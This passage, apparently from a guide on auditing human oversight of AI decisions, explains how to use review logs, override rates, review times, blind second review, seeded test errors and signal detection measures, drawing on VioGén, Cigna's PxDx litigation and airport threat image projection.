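Comparing groups may require sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health. The amended AI Act allows deployers to use such data to detect bias, but only where it is strictly necessary and other data won't do. One of the conditions in the Council of the EU's text is that no other party may access the data. An outside auditor may therefore have to specify the comparison, let the office run it, and check the method and totals without holding the records.

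## What override rates and review times can and cannot show

Having caseworkers decide claims afresh is slow, so managers who want to know whether review works usually look at how often reviewers override the AI and how long they take. Their software already produces both figures, which cover every case and take almost no work to collect. But neither figure shows whether a decision was correct, and both are only as accurate as the log they come from.

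### What the log needs to contain

For the invented benefits office, the auditor would ask for these fields on every claim:

| Field | What it is for |
|---|---|
| When the reviewer opened the claim and when they decided | Calculating the time spent |
| Which documents they opened, and for how long | Telling reading from waiting |
| The AI's recommendation and the software version | Establishing that the AI was involved and what the reviewer saw |
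| The decision, with any earlier decision on the same claim | Counting overrides, including those somebody later reversed |
| The reason for an override | Finding faults that reviewers keep correcting |
| A code for the reviewer | Comparing reviewers without naming them |
| The claim's place in the shift and the length of the queue | Looking for tiredness and haste |

Many systems record only the final decision and when it was made. If the AI's recommendation is also stored somewhere, an auditor can calculate an override rate, but not much else.

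### Checking that the log is true

The auditor can process a few test claims with a stopwatch and then check the log. On one claim, the auditor opens the file and does nothing for five minutes. On another, they change a refusal to a grant and back again. If the log shows five minutes of review for the first claim, the office's review times include idle time. If it shows only a refusal for the second, the software overwrites earlier decisions, and some overrides are missing from the log.

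Totals should also match. The office's AI makes 24,000 recommendations a month, so the log should contain 24,000 decisions, and there should be as many letters and payments. If 600 decisions are missing, someone may have approved them in a batch, or the system may have been down. Outages can be hard to learn about. *Interior se ve obligado a revelar los fallos del sistema* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that Spain's transparency council gave the interior ministry ten days to hand over the technical incidents recorded in VioGén, the police system for assessing domestic violence risk.

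The auditor can also compare the log with notes from sitting with reviewers, which show who was at the keyboard. Two people sharing a login will look like one very fast reviewer in the log. The auditor should find out who can edit the log, and either extract the data personally or watch someone do it.

### The 95% in Spain

Spain's VioGén system is probably the best-known example of a low override rate. Police officers fill in a questionnaire about the woman and her attacker, and the software assigns a risk level that determines her minimum protection. Officers keep that level in about 95% of cases. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces this figure to a 2014 study. Officials gave the New York Times roughly the same figure ten years later, according to The Star's reprint of the Times investigation, *An algorithm told police she was safe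 then her husband killed her* (2024).

Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit that relied on reverse engineering, concludes from the 95% figure that the decision is being left to an algorithm. In El Español's *VioGén 2.0, el nuevo sistema del Gobierno que 'blinda' a víctimas* (2026), the head of the university team now recalibrating the system says the ministry has always insisted that an algorithm can't decide alone. The figure doesn't settle this disagreement, because officers would also keep most scores if they checked each one carefully and found it reasonable.

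The deaths are more worrying than the percentage. In a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom police had assessed with VioGén, the New York Times found that 55 had a score of negligible or low risk. *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (The Star, 2025) reports that about 85% of active cases in November 2024 were labelled as little risk, so one would expect many of the victims to come from that group. If both figures described the same women, those with higher scores would have been about four times as likely to be killed, despite getting more protection. The figures cover different periods, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the score carries some information. An auditor would also want to know how many of the 55 files contained something that should have led an officer to raise the score, which an override rate can't show.

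The system's rules make agreement even harder to interpret. Under the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the current police protocol, officers may only raise the level. An officer who thinks a score is too high must keep it, and the log records this as agreement. Officers can also fill in the initial form as often as necessary for up to 72 hours, and only the last version becomes the consolidated assessment. An officer who distrusts a low score could therefore gather more information and answer the questions again without using the override. As with the Polish counsellors, the auditor would need the earlier versions of the form to see that judgement.

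Spain has since changed the software more than how officers review its scores. The 2025 version, VioGén 2, which officials said they had long planned, can no longer label a woman as facing no risk and requires police to enter more information. The next revision will add indicators such as attempted strangulation and attacks during pregnancy, according to El País' *El sistema Viogén ampliará sus indicadores de riesgo* (2026). Borraz (2026), in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*, reports that the next government will have to introduce that revision. Better indicators may well reduce wrong scores, but they won't show whether officers notice the remaining errors. An expert quoted in the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* said there are no good answers about how officers use the tool.

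### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's review system, PxDx, let them deny a claim without opening the patient's file.

An average of 1.2 seconds per claim can conceal large differences between claims. *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, from Becker's, repeats a former Cigna doctor's account of signing off on 50 denials in 10 seconds, or 0.2 seconds each. If doctors handled 99 of every 100 claims at that speed and spent 100 seconds on the last one, the average would still be about 1.2 seconds. An auditor would therefore want the time for every claim and a record of which ones the doctor approved together.

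In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, Cigna says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and wouldn't support the patients' case even if it were correct. Cigna says PxDx picks out services submitted without a diagnosis code, or other criterion, that the coverage policy requires, and that a doctor then looks at the procedure, the diagnosis, the policy and other basic information before approving a denial. In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" and says it used the process for high-volume, low-cost tests and treatments.

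This defence is partly right, since a doctor who knows the policy by heart could compare two codes in a few seconds, and spending ten minutes on a cheap test would be wasteful. But comparing the codes can only show that they don't match. It can't show that the patient's own doctor entered the wrong code, or that the file contains a good reason for the test. Before calling a review too short, an auditor has to establish what the organisation promised the review would cover.

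That promise also matters in court. Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023, and in March 2025 the judge dismissed their main claim for benefits. He let some of them pursue claims for breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to act in members' interests) and unfair competition, because Cigna itself requires a human doctor to evaluate the need for care, Courthouse News reported. Three of the six named plaintiffs left the case at that point because the judge accepted Cigna's argument, backed by an affidavit, that they lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* notes that patients often struggle to prove that an algorithm handled their claim. A log of when the tool was used would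 let a court check this within minutes.

On 30 October 2026 the patients asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million members, according to Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*. Under the schedule both sides proposed in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna would have until 11 January 2027 to respond. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. Cigna has already produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, so the true review times may eventually become public.

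### Two teams with the same override rate

The invented office shows why an override rate can't settle the matter by itself. On an average day the AI makes 1,200 recommendations, of which 60 are wrong and 1,140 are right. Imagine two teams that could review them:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 40% | 10% |
| False override rate | 1% | 2.5% |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 24 | 6 |
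| Correct recommendations overridden | 11 | 29 |
| Total overrides | 35 | 35 |
| Override rate | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Errors after review | 47 | 83 |

Team A removes 13 errors a day and Team B adds 23, but a manager who saw only the override rates would think the teams were equally good. The office would make fewer errors if the AI decided alone than if Team B reviewed its decisions.

This isn't a trick of the chosen numbers. Let E be the number of wrong recommendations, O the number of overrides and c the number of overrides that are right. Review removes c errors and adds O − c new ones, so the number left is:

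E − c + (O − c) = E + O − 2c

If the AI makes 60 errors and reviewers override 35 recommendations, c of them correctly, 95 − 2c errors remain after review. That ranges from 25, if every override is right, to 95, if none is. Review reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. The formula assumes that each claim has two possible outcomes, so overriding a wrong recommendation always produces the right outcome.

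Frequent disagreement with a system doesn't prove good judgement. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on judges who receive computer-generated risk scores. In the first randomised field trial, judges followed the advice only 70% of the time, so they can hardly have been rubber-stamping it. But their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who decided without it.

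An override rate becomes useful once the auditor has an estimate of the AI's error rate. Thirty-five overrides can catch at most 35 of 60 errors, so the detection rate can't exceed 58%. The office's criterion requires 90%, so both teams appear to fail even before anyone examines the overrides. But the estimate of 60 errors is uncertain, and the true number could be as low as 39. In that case the maximum detection rate would be almost exactly 90%, and the auditor would need more evidence before reporting a failure.

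### Whether time rises with difficulty

Average review times hide as much as override rates do. Suppose 900 of the office's daily claims are simple and 300 are hard. Reviewers who spend three minutes on every claim have the same average as reviewers who spend two minutes on each simple claim and six on each hard one, although the second group is at least responding to what is in the file.

To tell these patterns apart, the auditor needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the review times. The caseworkers who make the reference decisions could rate each claim's difficulty before anyone looks at the log. Counting pages takes less work, but a two-page claim can depend on a difficult rule. The auditor should then compare median review times, because a reviewer who answers the phone with a claim open can produce a 40-minute "review" that distorts the average.

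If review times are hardly longer for harder claims, reviewers are probably giving every claim the same quick look. Longer times on harder claims are encouraging, but a reviewer can study a hard claim for six minutes and still get it wrong. The auditor could also check whether reviewers take longer over wrong recommendations that they end up accepting. If they do, they may be noticing a problem but lack the confidence or time to act on it.

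### Decisions faster than anyone could read

A short review time can show by itself that a reviewer didn't read the whole file. Suppose a claim's documents contain 1,200 words and the fastest caseworker in the office reads 400 words a minute. Nobody there can read the file in less than three minutes, so a reviewer who confirmed the recommendation after 50 seconds didn't read all of it. The auditor can calculate this minimum for every claim and report the share of decisions made in less time.

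Reviewers often don't need to read every word. The third page of a standard form, for example, might contain only legal notices. The auditor should therefore calculate the minimum reading time only for the documents that the procedure requires reviewers to read, and compare those documents with the record of what reviewers opened. If a reviewer decides a case without opening a required medical certificate, that is clear evidence that they skipped that step, unless they saw the certificate somewhere else.

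A long review time isn't evidence of the opposite kind. The reviewer may have spent six minutes reading, or six minutes at lunch.

### Changes over a shift or a backlog

Tiredness and a growing queue can both weaken review, and auditors can use the log to see when this might be happening. The invented office decides about 200 claims an hour, so over a month it decides about 4,000 in each hour of the shift. Suppose reviewers override 4% of recommendations in the first hour and 1.8% in the last. Over the month, they would make 160 overrides in the first hour and 72 in the last, a gap far too large to be chance. On a single day, the counts would be eight and about four, a gap that could easily be chance.

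The auditor still has to rule out other explanations. For example, reviewers may do difficult claims first, while they are fresh, and leave easy ones until the end. If the software assigns claims in random order, the mix of easy and difficult claims should be about the same all day. Otherwise, the auditor should compare claims of similar difficulty and check whether reviewers also open fewer documents late in the shift.

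The same method works for backlogs. The auditor can compare each reviewer's decisions on days with a short queue and days with a long one, so that differences between reviewers don't affect the comparison. However, the claims themselves may differ on busy days. After a factory closure, the office could receive hundreds of simple, nearly identical applications, and a lower override rate that week would not be a concern.

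### Comparing reviewers who get similar cases

If the office assigns claims at random, every reviewer should receive about the same share of wrong recommendations. Each handles 2,400 claims a month, about 120 of them with a wrong recommendation. A reviewer who makes 24 overrides has caught at most about a fifth of those errors. The count alone doesn't show whether a colleague who makes 144 is catching most of the errors or overturning a lot of correct recommendations.

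Small differences in override rates between reviewers don't mean much. If everyone had the same underlying rate of 2.9%, a reviewer would average 70 overrides a month, and chance alone would usually put the monthly figure between 54 and 86. With ten reviewers, it wouldn't be surprising if one fell slightly outside that range. The auditor should also check that claims are assigned randomly by comparing how many refusals, long files and second-language claims each reviewer received. An office may quietly send the hardest claims to its best reviewers, who would then have longer review times and higher override rates.

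Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study that used random assignment to examine the decisions of 62 American judges. Some made better decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it, while others did worse. The better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances. The weaker ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although having such an address did little to predict misconduct. The sample is small, but the finding suggests that reviewers' reasons for overriding may matter more than how often they do it. An auditor could look for similar habits in the benefits office by comparing the claims that different reviewers override.

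### Blind second review

These analyses show where errors may be getting through, but not how many there are. To count them, the auditor needs a caseworker to decide some finished claims again, under the same blind conditions used for the reference decisions. Claims where the reviewer accepted the recommendation are the most important to include, because they contain every error that reviewers missed.

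Suppose the auditor draws 400 accepted recommendations and 100 overrides at random from each team's work. Typical results would be:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted recommendations that were wrong | 12 of 400 | 19 of 400 |
| Overrides that were right | 68 of 100 | 17 of 100 |
| Estimated errors caught per day | 24 | 6 |
| Estimated errors missed per day | 35 | 55 |
| Estimated detection rate | 41% | 10% |

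The difference between 12 and 19 could easily be chance, so a second review of accepted recommendations alone might not tell the teams apart, but the overrides make the difference immediately clear. To estimate the detection rate, the auditor needs both samples and has to scale each one up to the number of claims it represents.

Each team's 500 claims would take one caseworker about 11 six-hour days at eight minutes each. A second caseworker, also working blind, should then decide any claims on which the first disagreed with the reviewer.

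### Approving the actions of AI agents

A measure similar to the override rate is how often users approve the actions an AI agent proposes. A coding agent, for example, may ask permission before it runs a command or changes a file, and the user approves or refuses. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reported in March 2026 that users approve 93% of these requests. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published that February, it found that new users let the agent proceed without asking in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%.

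The usual worry is approval fatigue. If almost every request is harmless, people learn that reading requests rarely makes a difference, and they start to approve them without looking. Asking more often could then make the agent less safe, because people may approve a dangerous request along with hundreds of harmless ones. Anthropic made this argument in October 2025 for running its agent in a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can do limited damage. Sandboxing cut permission requests by 84% in the company's internal use.

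The argument is plausible, but a 93% approval rate doesn't prove it. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, five of them dangerous, and the user refuses 70. Those 70 refusals might include all five dangerous requests or none. It would be evidence of fatigue if users approved requests of similar length and risk faster as a session went on, and also let more of the dangerous requests through.

A user who stops approving each step may still be paying attention. Anthropic found that experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Experienced users may have moved from checking every action in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. That could be a reasonable way to supervise changes that are easy to undo, but it works poorly for payments or database deletions. An auditor should therefore calculate approval rates separately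 for actions that the user can't reverse.

### When staff know that someone is counting

Reviewers usually change their behaviour once they learn that managers are counting overrides or minutes. If the invented office decided that 35 overrides a day was too low and set a target of 60, Team A might meet it by overturning 25 more correct recommendations, perhaps on small claims where nobody is likely to complain. The override rate would rise to 5%, the same as the AI's error rate, but errors after review would rise from 47 to 72, more than the 60 there would be with no review.

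A minimum review time is just as easy to satisfy. If managers require two minutes per claim, reviewers can open the next file and answer emails until the time is up. Signs of this in the log may include a cluster of decisions just after the two-minute mark, documents opened and closed within a second, and identical reasons pasted into dozens of overrides.

As with observation, logs from before the announcement give the auditor a baseline. It also helps if the office doesn't use these figures to rank or reward individual reviewers, who should still know what the software records about them and why.

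Tracking review times can also improve the work, since some people will read more carefully if they know that a 20-second decision will stand out. The auditor can repeat the blind second review to find out whether this has happened. If review times have doubled and reviewers still miss as many errors as before, they are probably spending much of the added time waiting.

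## Placing known errors in reviewers' work

Blind second review is slow because most of the claims that caseworkers recheck contain no errors. In the invented office, caseworkers rechecked 400 of Team A's accepted recommendations and found only 12 missed errors. An auditor can learn more from each claim by planting seeded errors in a reviewer's ordinary work and counting how many the reviewer overrides. Seeded errors are recommendations the auditor knows to be wrong. This is the most direct test of whether people catch mistakes at working speed. It is also the most intrusive part of an audit, because it misleads staff and puts false recommendations into a system that pays real people.

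*Human review* is part of the audit toolkit from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. It lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as one option for making sure that reviewers' input is meaningful, but gives no procedure.

### Building errors from real failures

The best seeds are copies of mistakes the AI has already made, because made-up errors tend to be either too crude or too clever. The invented office's auditor has 40 such mistakes, which caseworkers confirmed while measuring how reliable the AI's outputs were. Changing the names, dates and amounts gives two or three versions of each, enough for 100 seeds.

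The seeds should also vary in difficulty. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 research papers to test AI reviewers, and graded each error as subtle, clear or blatant. A subtle numerical error might change a second decimal place, while a blatant one might make percentages add up to more than 100. They spread each paper's errors over three copies, so that no copy was implausibly full of mistakes, and kept a clean copy to count false alarms. For the benefits office, the levels might look like this:

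| Difficulty | Seeded recommendation | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Refuse, because income is over the limit | The payslip on the first page shows income below the limit |
| Medium | Refuse, because the latest payslip is over the limit | An earlier payslip shows that the latest one includes a one-off holiday payment |
| Hard | Grant, with no mention of a medical certificate | The benefit requires a certificate and the file doesn't contain one |

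Errors of omission are awkward to build, but it would be a mistake to leave them out. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several AI systems. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on AI-drafted legal documents, argues that a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the work the tool was supposed to do. A reviewer with three minutes per claim can rarely do that.

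The mix of difficulty affects the result as much as the reviewers do. Suppose the office's 100 seeds consist of 30 easy, 40 medium and 30 hard ones, and reviewers catch 21, 15 and 4 of them, for a total of 40. If the mix were 60 easy, 30 medium and 10 hard, reviewers with the same detection rates would catch about 55. The auditor should therefore match the mix to the AI's real errors, fix it before the test starts, and report the detection rate for each level as well as the total.

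### Confirming that the seeds work

Two qualified caseworkers should decide every seeded claim, mixed in with ordinary files so that they don't know it is a test. The auditor keeps a seeded claim only if both reach the reference decision from the documents alone, and records how long each took to find the error. An error that takes longer to find than reviewers have is still a fair test if real errors take that long too.

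A faulty planted error makes reviewers look worse than they are. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), researchers planted wrong figures in AI-written drafts and had an AI reviewer check them against a database. Midway through, they discovered that three company names contained an invisible formatting character, so every lookup of those companies failed. A small trial with people who won't take part in the test should expose most such problems.

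Seeds must also look like ordinary claims. Invented files often have perfectly straight scans or documents all created on the same afternoon. The auditor can mix 20 seeds with 20 real claims and ask a caseworker from another office to sort them. A caseworker who guessed would get about 20 of the 40 right. If the caseworker gets 30 right, the seeds look artificial, and reviewers may learn to spot them without checking anything.

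### Keeping seeded claims away from the public

Every seeded claim belongs to an invented claimant, so nobody goes without rent money if a reviewer confirms a wrongful refusal. But if a seeded claim gets into the evening run of letters and payments, the office could send a demand to a real address or money to a real account.

The auditor needs at least two independent barriers. One is a hidden marker that makes the evening run skip the claim. Another is contact and bank details that lead only to the audit team. The phone number matters because a conscientious reviewer may ring the claimant. Before each run, the duty manager checks that the system has held back as many seeds as the auditor put in that day, and halts the run if the numbers differ. The office also has to keep seeds out of its statistics, its fraud checks and any data the supplier uses to retrain the AI.

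It makes sense to try the procedure on a copy of the system first. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* recommends an isolated environment for testing AI tools that handle patients' messages, because early trials in a live records system could endanger patients. Running the whole test on a copy would be safer still, but we would learn little about how reviewers work on an ordinary day, because they would know that none of the claims were real and would have no queue building up.

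Real claimants can also lose out because reviewers spend time on seeds instead of on their claims. Suppose the auditor plants 24 seeds a day. To keep each reviewer's load at 120 claims, the auditor withdraws 24 real claims and has other qualified staff decide them the same day. At eight minutes each, that takes one person a little over three hours.

### What to record

For each seed, the auditor records the decision, the time the reviewer took, the documents they opened and any reason they gave. Some responses will be ambiguous. For example, a reviewer may ask for another document, or may override a wrongful refusal because they misread the rules, without noticing the planted error. The auditor should decide in advance how to count these responses. A sensible rule is to count a decision as a detection if it stops the error from taking effect, and to report separately how many of these decisions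 were made for the wrong reason.

These records help explain the misses. Suppose reviewers miss 60 of the 100 seeds, 42 because they never opened the document that showed the error and 18 because they opened it and still confirmed the recommendation. More training on the benefit rules might help with the 18, but it won't do much for the 42, because reviewers can't notice an error in a document they haven't opened. For those, they need more time or a screen that shows them the documents. In *Counting the Bandages*, an AI reviewer caught 32% of the planted figures when it could look up one fact per draft, 48% with three lookups and all of them with nine, though people won't follow the same curve.

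### Threat image projection at airports

Airport security is the best-studied precedent. Real bombs and guns are so rare in hand luggage that an airport could wait years to find out whether its staff would notice one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection (TIP), in which the X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag. The security officer, or screener, presses a button after spotting a threat. The machine then shows whether the threat was a projection, and also displays a message if the screener misses a projection (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*).

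*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,199,838 of these events from 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The machines were set to project a threat onto 2.9% of bags. Screeners knew that TIP was monitoring them, but not which bags would contain a projection.

The researchers wanted to know how many events it takes to tell good screeners from weaker ones. They judged this by reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that comes from real differences between them rather than chance. To estimate it, they split each screener's events into two random halves and checked how closely the two scores matched across all screeners. About 100 events per person gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. Where a score has consequences for an individual, they recommend at least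 0.8, which took an average of 214 events, and ideally more than 0.9, which took an average of 481.

Reliability fell over the four years. In the first six months, 93 events were enough for a reliability of 0.7, but in the last six months it took 189, and more than half the screeners hadn't seen that many. The average detection rate had risen above 90%, so most screeners scored near the top and their scores differed little. Screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the images, but Buser and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations. They advise airports to replace the easiest images as the average approaches 90%, and an office that reuses its seeds should do the same.

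TIP scores were also somewhat related to how well screeners found real objects. The airport regularly sent people through security with real weapons or imitation bombs hidden in their bags, and the researchers compared the results of 1,184 of these covert tests with the TIP scores of the 468 screeners involved. Screeners found 79% of the items. A screener whose TIP score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. The link is useful but not strong, and an earlier study by other researchers found a correlation in one set of data and none in another.

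Screeners did better on the projections than in the covert tests, which suggests that the projections were easier. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating artifact effects in threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening*, found visible flaws in about one projected image in six, although these had only a small effect on detection. An auditor should expect some planted claims to have visible flaws too, and should not present the detection rate for planted claims as the rate for real errors. The invented office can compare the two rates using its blind second review, which put Team A's detection rate for real errors at 41%. If Team A caught 70% of the planted claims, the auditor would have good reason to think the claims were too easy to spot or the test had made people more careful.

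The airport system also didn't record false alarms properly, because screeners stop bags for ordinary reasons too, such as a large bottle of water. A screener who flagged every bag would have had a perfect score, a problem that an office can avoid.

### Why rare errors are easier to miss

People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the original experiment, in which people missed 7% of targets at 50% prevalence and 30% at 1% prevalence. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and it affects radiologists and airport screeners too.

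*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets are rare. People needed much stronger evidence before they would report a target, but their ability to tell one from a distraction did not change reliably. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, a pattern that can arise when journals reject weak results, so the true shift may be smaller than the average. The experiments involved searching pictures or arrays of letters, and reading a benefit claim may not work in exactly the same way. The basic mechanism still seems likely to carry over, since a reviewer who has confirmed 50 good recommendations in a row has little reason to expect a bad one next.

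Even an AI reviewer checked less when told that errors were rare. In *Counting the Bandages*, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft when the researchers told it that 3% of drafts contained an error, although the true share was 30%.

This is why an auditor can't just plant more seeds to finish sooner. In the invented office, the AI is wrong 5% of the time. Planting 24 seeds among 1,200 claims raises the share of wrong recommendations to about 7%, a change reviewers are unlikely to notice. Planting 240 a day would raise it to 24%. Reviewers would soon learn that about one recommendation in four was wrong and check more suspiciously, so their detection rate would be higher during the audit than after it.

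People can also learn from planted errors where to look. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a T among Ls. Adding 50 screens with a planted T to 250 ordinary ones helped them find more of the Ts in the ordinary screens. In another version, students had to look for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were of one kind, students got no better at finding the other. In a third experiment, eye tracking showed that they looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often. If most of the office's planted errors involve payslips, reviewers may start to read payslips closely and continue to skim medical certificates, and the audit would overstate how well they check documents other than payslips.

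An office might leave the seeds in permanently to keep reviewers more alert, as airports do. This could be worthwhile, but the evidence is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies in an earlier set of experiments, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and they also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each case.

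Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial increased the shift towards answering "nothing there", probably because it kept reminding people how rare targets are. Airport screeners may also assume that a bag is safe once the machine reports that it contains no projected threat. An audit meant to measure normal work should therefore give feedback only at the end.

### How many seeds the office needs

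At 24 seeds a day, the invented office reaches 100 seeds in just over four working days. If reviewers catch 40 of them, the Wilson method gives a 95% interval of 31% to 50% for the detection rate. That is imprecise, but it's enough to show that the rate is well below the required 90%.

The interval treats the 100 results as independent, and they probably aren't. A careful reviewer may catch most of their ten seeds and a hurried one hardly any. A common correction divides the number of seeds by:

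1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of seeds per reviewer, and ρ measures how alike one reviewer's results are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's) to 1 (identical). With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the 100 seeds give as much information as about 53 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 28% and 53%. The auditor should use this correction if the conclusion is meant to hold when staff change, but it isn't needed for a conclusion about these ten people alone, provided that each received the same number of seeds. Near-identical versions of one mistake cause a similar problem, because anyone who misses one version will probably miss the next.

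Smaller categories of error need more seeds. If only 25 of the 100 seeds are wrongful refusals, the errors that hurt claimants most, and reviewers catch ten of them, the detection rate for wrongful refusals could be anywhere from 23% to 59%. The auditor can plant more wrongful refusals and then weight the results to get the overall rate, as in the reliability sample.

Judging individuals takes far longer. Each reviewer receives an average of 2.4 seeds a day, so giving all ten 100 seeds each takes about 42 working days, or two months. Even then, a reviewer who caught 40 of them would have the same interval of 31% to 50%. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about 89 working days if the airport's figures applied to the office, but they may not, because reliability depends on how much people really differ. An office with a few excellent reviewers and a few terrible ones could tell them apart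 sooner.

### Telling inability from reluctance

A low detection rate can occur because reviewers cannot tell wrong recommendations from right ones, or because they have doubts but let the recommendation stand. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates these two causes. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose applying it to people who oversee AI. They distinguish sensitivity, which is how well someone can detect errors, from response bias, which is how readily they report an error given the evidence they perceive.

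The calculation needs the detection rate, H, and the false override rate, F. The seeds supply H. For F, the auditor can take ordinary claims that reviewers handled on the same days, have caseworkers confirm blind that the AI was right, and count how many of these the reviewers overrode. Sensitivity, d′, and the criterion, c, which measures response bias, are then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2

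The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and smaller proportions give negative values. A d′ of 0 means reviewers override right and wrong recommendations equally often. A positive c means they lean towards accepting recommendations.

Suppose the office's reviewers have Team A's rates, H = 0.40 and F = 0.01. Then z(H) is −0.253 and z(F) is −2.326, so d′ is 2.07 and c is 1.29. Team B, which overrode as many recommendations, has H = 0.10 and F = 0.025, so its d′ is 0.68 and its c is 1.62. Team B can hardly tell good recommendations from bad, so encouraging its members to override more would mostly create new mistakes.

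Team A's d′ shows that it can tell wrong recommendations from correct ones, but not well enough to meet the office's criterion of 90% detection with 2% false overrides, which would take a d′ of about 3.3. If Team A tried to catch 90% of errors just by being more suspicious, it would also overturn about 21% of correct recommendations, or more than 240 a day. The office therefore has to make errors easier to see. Gaube and colleagues list reasons why people miss the cues they need, including badly designed screens, too little time to look, and gaps in attention, motivation or training. In this office, the likely remedies are more minutes per claim and documents that open next to the recommendation, which would improve what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access.

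When only 5% of the AI's recommendations are wrong, some reluctance to reject them is sensible. If every mistake counts equally, the criterion that leads to the fewest mistakes is the logarithm of the odds that a recommendation is right, divided by d′. That is ln(0.95 ÷ 0.05) ÷ 2.07, or 1.42. Team A's c of 1.29 is close to this, so although it looks like excessive deference to the AI, it isn't a good reason to tell reviewers to be bolder.

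The answer changes when some errors do more harm. The AI recommends 240 refusals each day, of which 15 are wrong. If one wrongful refusal is as bad as ten wrongful grants, the odds of 225 to 15 are divided by ten, and the best criterion for refusals falls to about 0.2. If Team A has the same d′ for refusals as for other claims, it would catch about 12 of the 15 wrongful refusals instead of six, but it would also turn about 24 correct refusals into wrongful grants, compared with two now. Counting each wrongful grant as one point and each wrongful refusal as ten, total harm would fall from 92 points to 54. The office's 2% limit on false overrides wouldn't allow this, which is a good reason to set a separate limit for refusals.

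Lowering c mainly requires making overrides less work and less risky for the reviewer. The office could drop the four-minute written justification for refusals, or have managers say plainly that nobody will be blamed for a reasonable override. The debrief can help confirm that reluctance is the problem, since reviewers who noticed an error and let it go can usually explain why.

Reporting both measures to two decimal places overstates their precision. If F comes from three false overrides in 300 correct recommendations, its interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.9%, and that alone would put d′ anywhere between 1.6 and 2.5. The formulas also assume that reviewers' impressions of right and wrong recommendations follow bell curves of equal width, and they can't be used directly when a reviewer catches every error or none, because z is then infinite. Caruso and colleagues replace a rate of 1 with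 1 − 1/(2N) and a rate of 0 with 1/(2N), where N is the number of cases, so a reviewer who caught all ten seeds would be scored as catching 95%.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker extend the approach to unfair outputs, which requires someone to choose a standard of fairness first. For example, the auditor could count it as an error when two claims that differ only in the applicant's first language get different recommendations. A reviewer who sees only one of the two claims can't compare them, so testing whether reviewers notice unfairness requires showing them both claims or a summary of many. Most offices don't give their reviewers either.

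### Consent, staff representation and discipline

A secret test would give the cleanest measurement because reviewers wouldn't be on their guard, but it would deceive them about whether their employer is testing them. Reviewers who found out might never trust an auditor again. The airport's approach is a reasonable compromise. The office tells reviewers that test claims will appear at some point over the next few months, what the test is for, and who will see the results. It doesn't tell them which claims are tests or when they will start.

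Reviewers may well check more carefully for the first few days after such an announcement, so the auditor can wait a few weeks before planting any errors and compare the early results with later ones. The log from before the announcement is again a baseline.

Individual consent forms protect reviewers less than they seem to, because it is hard to say no to an employer. Negotiating the terms with a union or works council is better, and in some countries the law gives staff representatives a say over technology that monitors employees. The agreement should set out how long the test will last, who may see individual results and when the auditor will delete them. Representatives can also look at a few sample seeds to judge whether they are fair, provided those seeds stay out of the test. Managers shouldn't know which claims are seeded, since some would be tempted to warn their teams.

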